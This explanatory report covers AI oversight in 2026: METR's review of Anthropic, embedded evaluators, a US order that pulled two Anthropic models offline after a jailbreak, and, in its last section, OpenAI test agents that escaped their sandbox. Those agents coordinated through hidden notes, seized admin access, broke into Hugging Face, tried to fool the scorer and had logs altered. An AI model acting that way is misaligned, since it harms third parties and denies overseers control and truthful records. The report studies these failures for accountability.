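Still, the delay is probably real. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, described it as something that might slow the company down, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. On the day the essay came out, eleven days after the listing, the shares rose 15.9 percent. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently did not regard it as a disaster.

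### What METR found at Anthropic

Each of these decisions depended on a company's judgement of its own models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI, carried out the best test of that judgement. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help build better models, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

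METR used an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR estimated overall that models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

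It attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain that share is. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 because it included unreleased models. One of these, Model 2, was already more capable than Mythos 5 when Anthropic described it in August (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). An official who tested only released products would have seen less of the acceleration.

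Anthropic had given a calmer picture in its August risk report, which covered events up to mid-July. It said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's figure of "twice" dates from October and measures something somewhat different from Anthropic's. The later date does not excuse the August report, though, because METR was criticising its account of what was already happening when Anthropic wrote it.

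METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in its review of the February risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The August report also revealed that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company then raised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

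Anthropic's estimates of how much AI helps its staff have not all been biased in the same direction. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that Anthropic's figure for how much Mythos helped its staff was probably much too high. By October, staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders have made mistakes too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Neither Anthropic nor outsiders can reliably estimate AI's effect on their own, which is a good reason to have several groups look at the same data.

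The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic, which had already promised to report on where it stood, agreed in part five days after METR published. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones, though either reason is enough under the policy.

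### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That would make matters worse if AI research is already moving too fast.

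That is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a second evaluator or a government agency bound to secrecy, which could check whether METR had drawn the right conclusions. Currently, the company under review also decides which evidence is too dangerous to publish.

METR is funded by donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its work. However, the companies give it access to models and free use of them. Its research would be hard to do without that access, so the companies have some influence over METR even if they never use it.

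### Dismissals and resignations

A framework also depends on employees being willing to report bad news. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

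Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the messages. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen whoever is right, because colleagues may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

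Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His resignation brought worries about AI safety into the mainstream, as Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

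Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than most because Robinson had led the work on the documents the public is supposed to use to judge OpenAI. Still, a resignation is weaker evidence than a test result, and people who leave may have other grievances.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same promise. Embedded evaluators can examine a model during training and internal use, which pre-release tests cannot cover.

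Ordinary outside testing has often been shallow. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators frequently have limited model access, information and time, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, 33 days after the promise. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may question these publicly if it does not reveal what was removed.

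Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will check the company's alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against OpenAI, whether they have tried to, and whether the company would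 notice.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Freely only with staff OpenAI has approved |
| Off limits | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
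| Company's say over publication | Redactions in categories fixed in advance | May request redactions of confidential information |
| Evaluator's answer | Can object in public | Can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

Apollo cannot publish something it learned from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, a restriction that could matter a good deal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* bar OpenAI from asking for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's announcement adds that the company can ask assessors to delay publication.

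Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both her objection and OpenAI's reply that there are no standards for such evaluations yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

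Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) These terms may produce useful studies, but they fall well short of what Altman promised.

Anthropic's terms are better, though not complete. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, but it makes that decision itself. It compares the evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, which overstates the evaluators' independence and power. A bank cannot choose its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the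 bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only publish its findings.

Outsiders with access have found flaws that the companies missed. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. According to METR's list of recent work, a METR employee and a Redwood researcher did the same at OpenAI in October, with a similar result. In both cases the company could fix the flaws before a model exploited them.

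### Developers with weaker programmes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest programmes on paper. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, the first two got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers in the index, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or slightly lower. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its year-old grades do not reflect any of the decisions made in 2026, and they rely heavily on what companies disclose. A developer that did careful work but published nothing would score badly, though it would also give the public no reason to trust it.

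A framework restrains only the company that adopts it. In September, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. But endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice, whereas Anthropic gave up weeks of training and OpenAI gave up a release.

Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. In his November essay, he calls for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and let regulators block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them tightly enough to stop xAI, Meta or even Anthropic from gaming them. Legal power to stop a training run would help prevent this only if officials could understand the evidence,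 and most people who can now do so work for the developers or depend on them for access.

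## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a law written for other purposes to bar all foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models. The order forced Anthropic to withdraw the models after it had released them, and within five hours the company had switched both off for every customer in the world. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government testing of new models voluntary.

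### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had called off a first version of the executive order on 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony. Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's adviser David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). That draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed version allows 30.

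The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then offer the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The period ends when the first outside companies get the model, which is earlier than the public release Sheehan gives as the end point.

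The order also states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, as the first Mythos had in April.

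Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

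On Friday at about 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

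A US official later said that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (Axios, *How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If this account is right, the ban on foreigners was a legal means of withdrawing the models completely.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, rejected Anthropic's first changes, according to the same official, and the company made more. Meanwhile, the government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6.

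| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Selected partners | Not released |
| 12 June | Offline | Offline | Not released |
| 26 June | Offline | Approved US organisations | Approved partners |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | Approved partners |
| 1 July | Open to the public | US organisations, with others to follow | Approved partners |
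| 9 July | Open to the public | Selected partners | Open to the public |

More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

### How export law reached an online service

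If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its own office, American export law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence for something. Anthropic received one of these notices, which lawyers call "is informed" letters.

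Lutnick cited two powers. One, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

It is doubtful whether either power covers the use of a chatbot. A Fable user sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated remote access to software as not being an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

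The government's best reply may be that access could give away some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chatting with a model one.

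Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, in which some of a model's answers would count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't mention particular answers.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. It accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

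Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Was the jailbreak serious?

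Lutnick's letter gave no specific reasons, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

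Anthropic published more detail at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

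Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outside experts broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government had badly overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending their own systems ask every day. More than 100 security leaders made a similar case in an open letter on 14 June, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

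All this is good evidence that the examples in the report were harmless, but weaker evidence about what else the trick might have unlocked, which officials also needed to know. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block requests and answers that could help a hacker. It sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got only that far, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour.

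The US official said the government also ran its own tests, but the results remain unknown. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the official says CAISI rejected the first fixes. Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this particular weakness fixed.

### A relationship already in trouble

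Administration officials complained more about how Anthropic behaved than about the code. Sacks wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak unimportant and refused to fix it. Another official said the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released Fable anyway. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The company also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Earlier, a source close to Anthropic had said only that officials knew the launch date and did not object.

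The two sides had been in dispute for months. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Sacks and a White House official said this dispute was unrelated to the June directive.

A dispute over Mythos seems more relevant. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. According to the same report, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

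*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the decision, that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the controls. Anthropic says officials never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was a major reason, it would explain why proof that weaker models could do the same tasks didn't persuade officials. But nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese group used Mythos.

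Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that others blamed the company's own publicity. They thought Anthropic had given the government a justification by calling Mythos too dangerous for general release. That criticism is a little unfair, since the company was warning of a real danger, but it helps explain why officials took any weakness in Fable's safeguards so seriously.

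### What the new safeguards achieved

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says what gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

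When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. But Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's own evidence, the fix did very little to hinder an attacker, unless Opus's own safeguards stopped the request.

Anthropic admitted that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so people who had chosen Fable sometimes got the older model. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate to compare with the 99 percent. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that Fable blocked basic biology questions. A filter against hacking would explain the coding complaint but not the biology one.

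Anthropic's promises to the government may matter more than the classifier. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, let them test the safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years.

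It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides had no agreed way to measure how bad Amazon's discovery was. The weakness is that developers are drafting a scale that officials may later use to judge them.

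### What the shutdown cost

Fable had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. But Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost access for nearly three weeks. Organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software lost it for at least two weeks. Foreign partners lost it for longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating over their access on 30 June.

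Attackers lost Fable too, but they could still use the other models that found the same flaws, including Kimi, whose weights anyone can download. While Fable was offline, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had the top score among available models on one test of long tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

Some security experts feared that, in the longer term, companies might remove their models' ability to find vulnerabilities if the government punished them for it. Defenders need that ability as much as attackers do (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Investors worried that the government might switch off Anthropic's products again whenever it liked, but the company still listed its shares in November.

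Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the money lost or evidence that the shutdown prevented an attack. Without either, it is hard to call the directive a success, especially since Anthropic could have kept Fable running while it made the software update that ended the directive.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

In late June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said officials stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".

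OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It sent customers' names to the government, and officials gave their views (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Altman told staff more bluntly in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (The Information). He added that OpenAI had told officials it did not want this arrangement in the long term. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

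OpenAI's framework did not require the limited release. In its tests the model found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below its "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company called the limited release voluntary. It had been talking to officials about the model since before the Anthropic shutdown, but by late June it also knew that refusing might lead to an order like the one Anthropic received.

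OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders can't judge whether the review caught anything important. The review was less disruptive than the Anthropic directive because no customer had yet built anything on the public version.

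### An order compared with a published rule

The shutdown came about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent. Nothing in China's filing system, where a new model usually waits months, moves that fast. If Fable really had let amateurs break into banks, acting within a day might have mattered a great deal.

A Chinese developer, though, can run the published tests on its own model and roughly predict the result before it files. Anthropic couldn't do this because the US government had published no limit on hacking ability and no standard for how well safeguards must resist a jailbreak. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no current model has. Anthropic warned that applying such a standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

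Critics also worry about favouritism. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the American approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company cannot show that officials treated it worse than a rival. Given Anthropic's history with the administration, even a sound decision was bound to look like retaliation.

China's published tests do not measure how well a model can hack, so Fable could have passed them with the same jailbreak in place. Chinese officials also issue sudden orders, such as the one to Meta over Manus. Both countries use written standards and one-off orders, and predictability depends mostly on which of the two a government uses.

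As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce publish the technical features that make a model a concern and apply them to every developer. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress sets out in law. But a developer could tune its model to score just below a published limit, which may be one reason the tests under the June executive order are classified. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still give a company written reasons, a deadline and someone to appeal to.

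### The voluntary programme since June

Officials dealt with Fable and GPT-5.6 before the testing programme existed. On 3 July, four weeks before the deadline, people familiar with the work told Axios that much work remained on a clear process with timelines and transparency standards. GPT-5.6 came out six days later, after talks that Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes as case by case and in real time.

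Testing was still voluntary in November, when Amodei called for a law to make it compulsory.

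## AI agents that broke into outside systems during company tests

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a limited preview that US officials had requested. That week it was also testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that it never meant to release. The tests ran the models in a sandbox as AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves using software tools. Some of the agents got onto the internet on 8 July, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

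### Warnings from May to July

The model that drove most of the attack came from training runs that OpenAI began in May and June. In many of these runs, OpenAI gave the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. On 8 May one agent received a task it could not finish because the files it needed were online. Over the next few days other agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal service OpenAI provided for installing software. By 26 May some had reached the internet through that service. An internal team noticed some of this at about the time it happened, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

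On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic caused an outage in the software service, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the service offline, closed the security hole, told the software's maker and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

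| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and a team notices some of it around then | 46 before |
| 27 June | An alert goes off, but staff let the test run | 14 before |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents control an internal service | 6 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 3 before |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and stay until 13 July | 0 |
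| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 after |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 after |

In early July OpenAI's staff responded to the software flaw as a good security team would, but they seem to have treated it as the whole problem. The models had been looking for ways out for two months and were likely to find another. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the notes between agents meant. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

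### Hugging Face found the intruder first

Hugging Face detected the break-in early in the week of 13 July, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. It removed the intruder, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing its credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials but had not tampered with the models the company hosts for the public. OpenAI later found that its agents had also copied four private code repositories. The attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

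Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but not whose model it used. It first tried to reconstruct the more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code and the filters could not distinguish a victim's requests from a hacker's. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Fable's users had complained of the same kind of over-blocking a couple of weeks earlier, but in this case it hindered the defence against a real attack.

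OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems. Agents had gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned it was responsible, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

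Luck played a large part in this. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI itself, unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to make the connection.

### Where the accounts disagree

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) dates the first attempt to escape to around 9 July, but OpenAI's records show agents on the internet a day earlier. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's report gives the same dates. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* gives 9 to 13 July, based on Hugging Face's later analysis.

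The longer period probably includes preparations elsewhere. On 9 July, agents broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and later used it as a base for the main attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. In total, OpenAI's models got into four accounts on four services, according to Fortune (2026).

The date of the companies' first contact is also disputed. Reuters puts it on or around 20 July, OpenAI's report puts it on 17 July, and Willison's timeline, which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, puts it on 16 July. Reuters' sources may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own role. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. A month later, OpenAI's report confirmed the story's main point, that the company had failed to notice for days.

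### What the agents were trying to do

At first, the break-in looked like a search for test answers. In an analysis quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents had guessed its site might host ExploitGym's solutions. OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for solutions online.

METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning and came to a different view. They concluded that by the time of the attack, the agents could already produce the answer to any task without solving it properly, and that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept those answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that 1,200 agents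 had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned others to alter the records of what they had done.

If agents break in only to get the answers, a company can guard against this by keeping the answers out of reach. Agents that try to fool the scorer may also tamper with the logs that staff rely on to find out what happened. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

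OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. They could explain the attack well, but that period excluded the warnings in May and June and the week after the break-in, when OpenAI failed to connect the break-in with its own tests. OpenAI's staff had the most to answer for in those excluded periods, and the public has only the company's account of them.

That account contains some unflattering evidence. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked. The company also reviewed earlier training and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for going out of bounds to finish a task. This behaviour became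 more common during one of the training runs, but OpenAI measured it only after the attack.

### Why a release check would have missed it

OpenAI was using the main model in this attack only for internal research and says it never intended to release it (OpenAI, 2026). China would not have required a filing for such a model. The voluntary American scheme would not have applied either, because it covers only models that a developer is about to share with outside partners.

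OpenAI had just discussed GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model, with the government. But the version users get has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the tests to measure the model's full hacking ability. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Suppose a model misbehaved in one test run out of ten without those instructions and software, and in one out of a thousand with them. A check of 300 runs on the public version would then have about a 74 percent chance of finding nothing (0.999^300). Officials could reasonably pass such a product and still learn little about what the same model might do inside the laboratory.

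Moving the check earlier would not solve the problem by itself, because this accident happened during a safety test. If a law requires developers to test hacking ability more often, they will run capable models with the safeguards off more often. Such a law also needs to set security requirements for the test environment and specify who must monitor it.

### Anthropic searches its own tests

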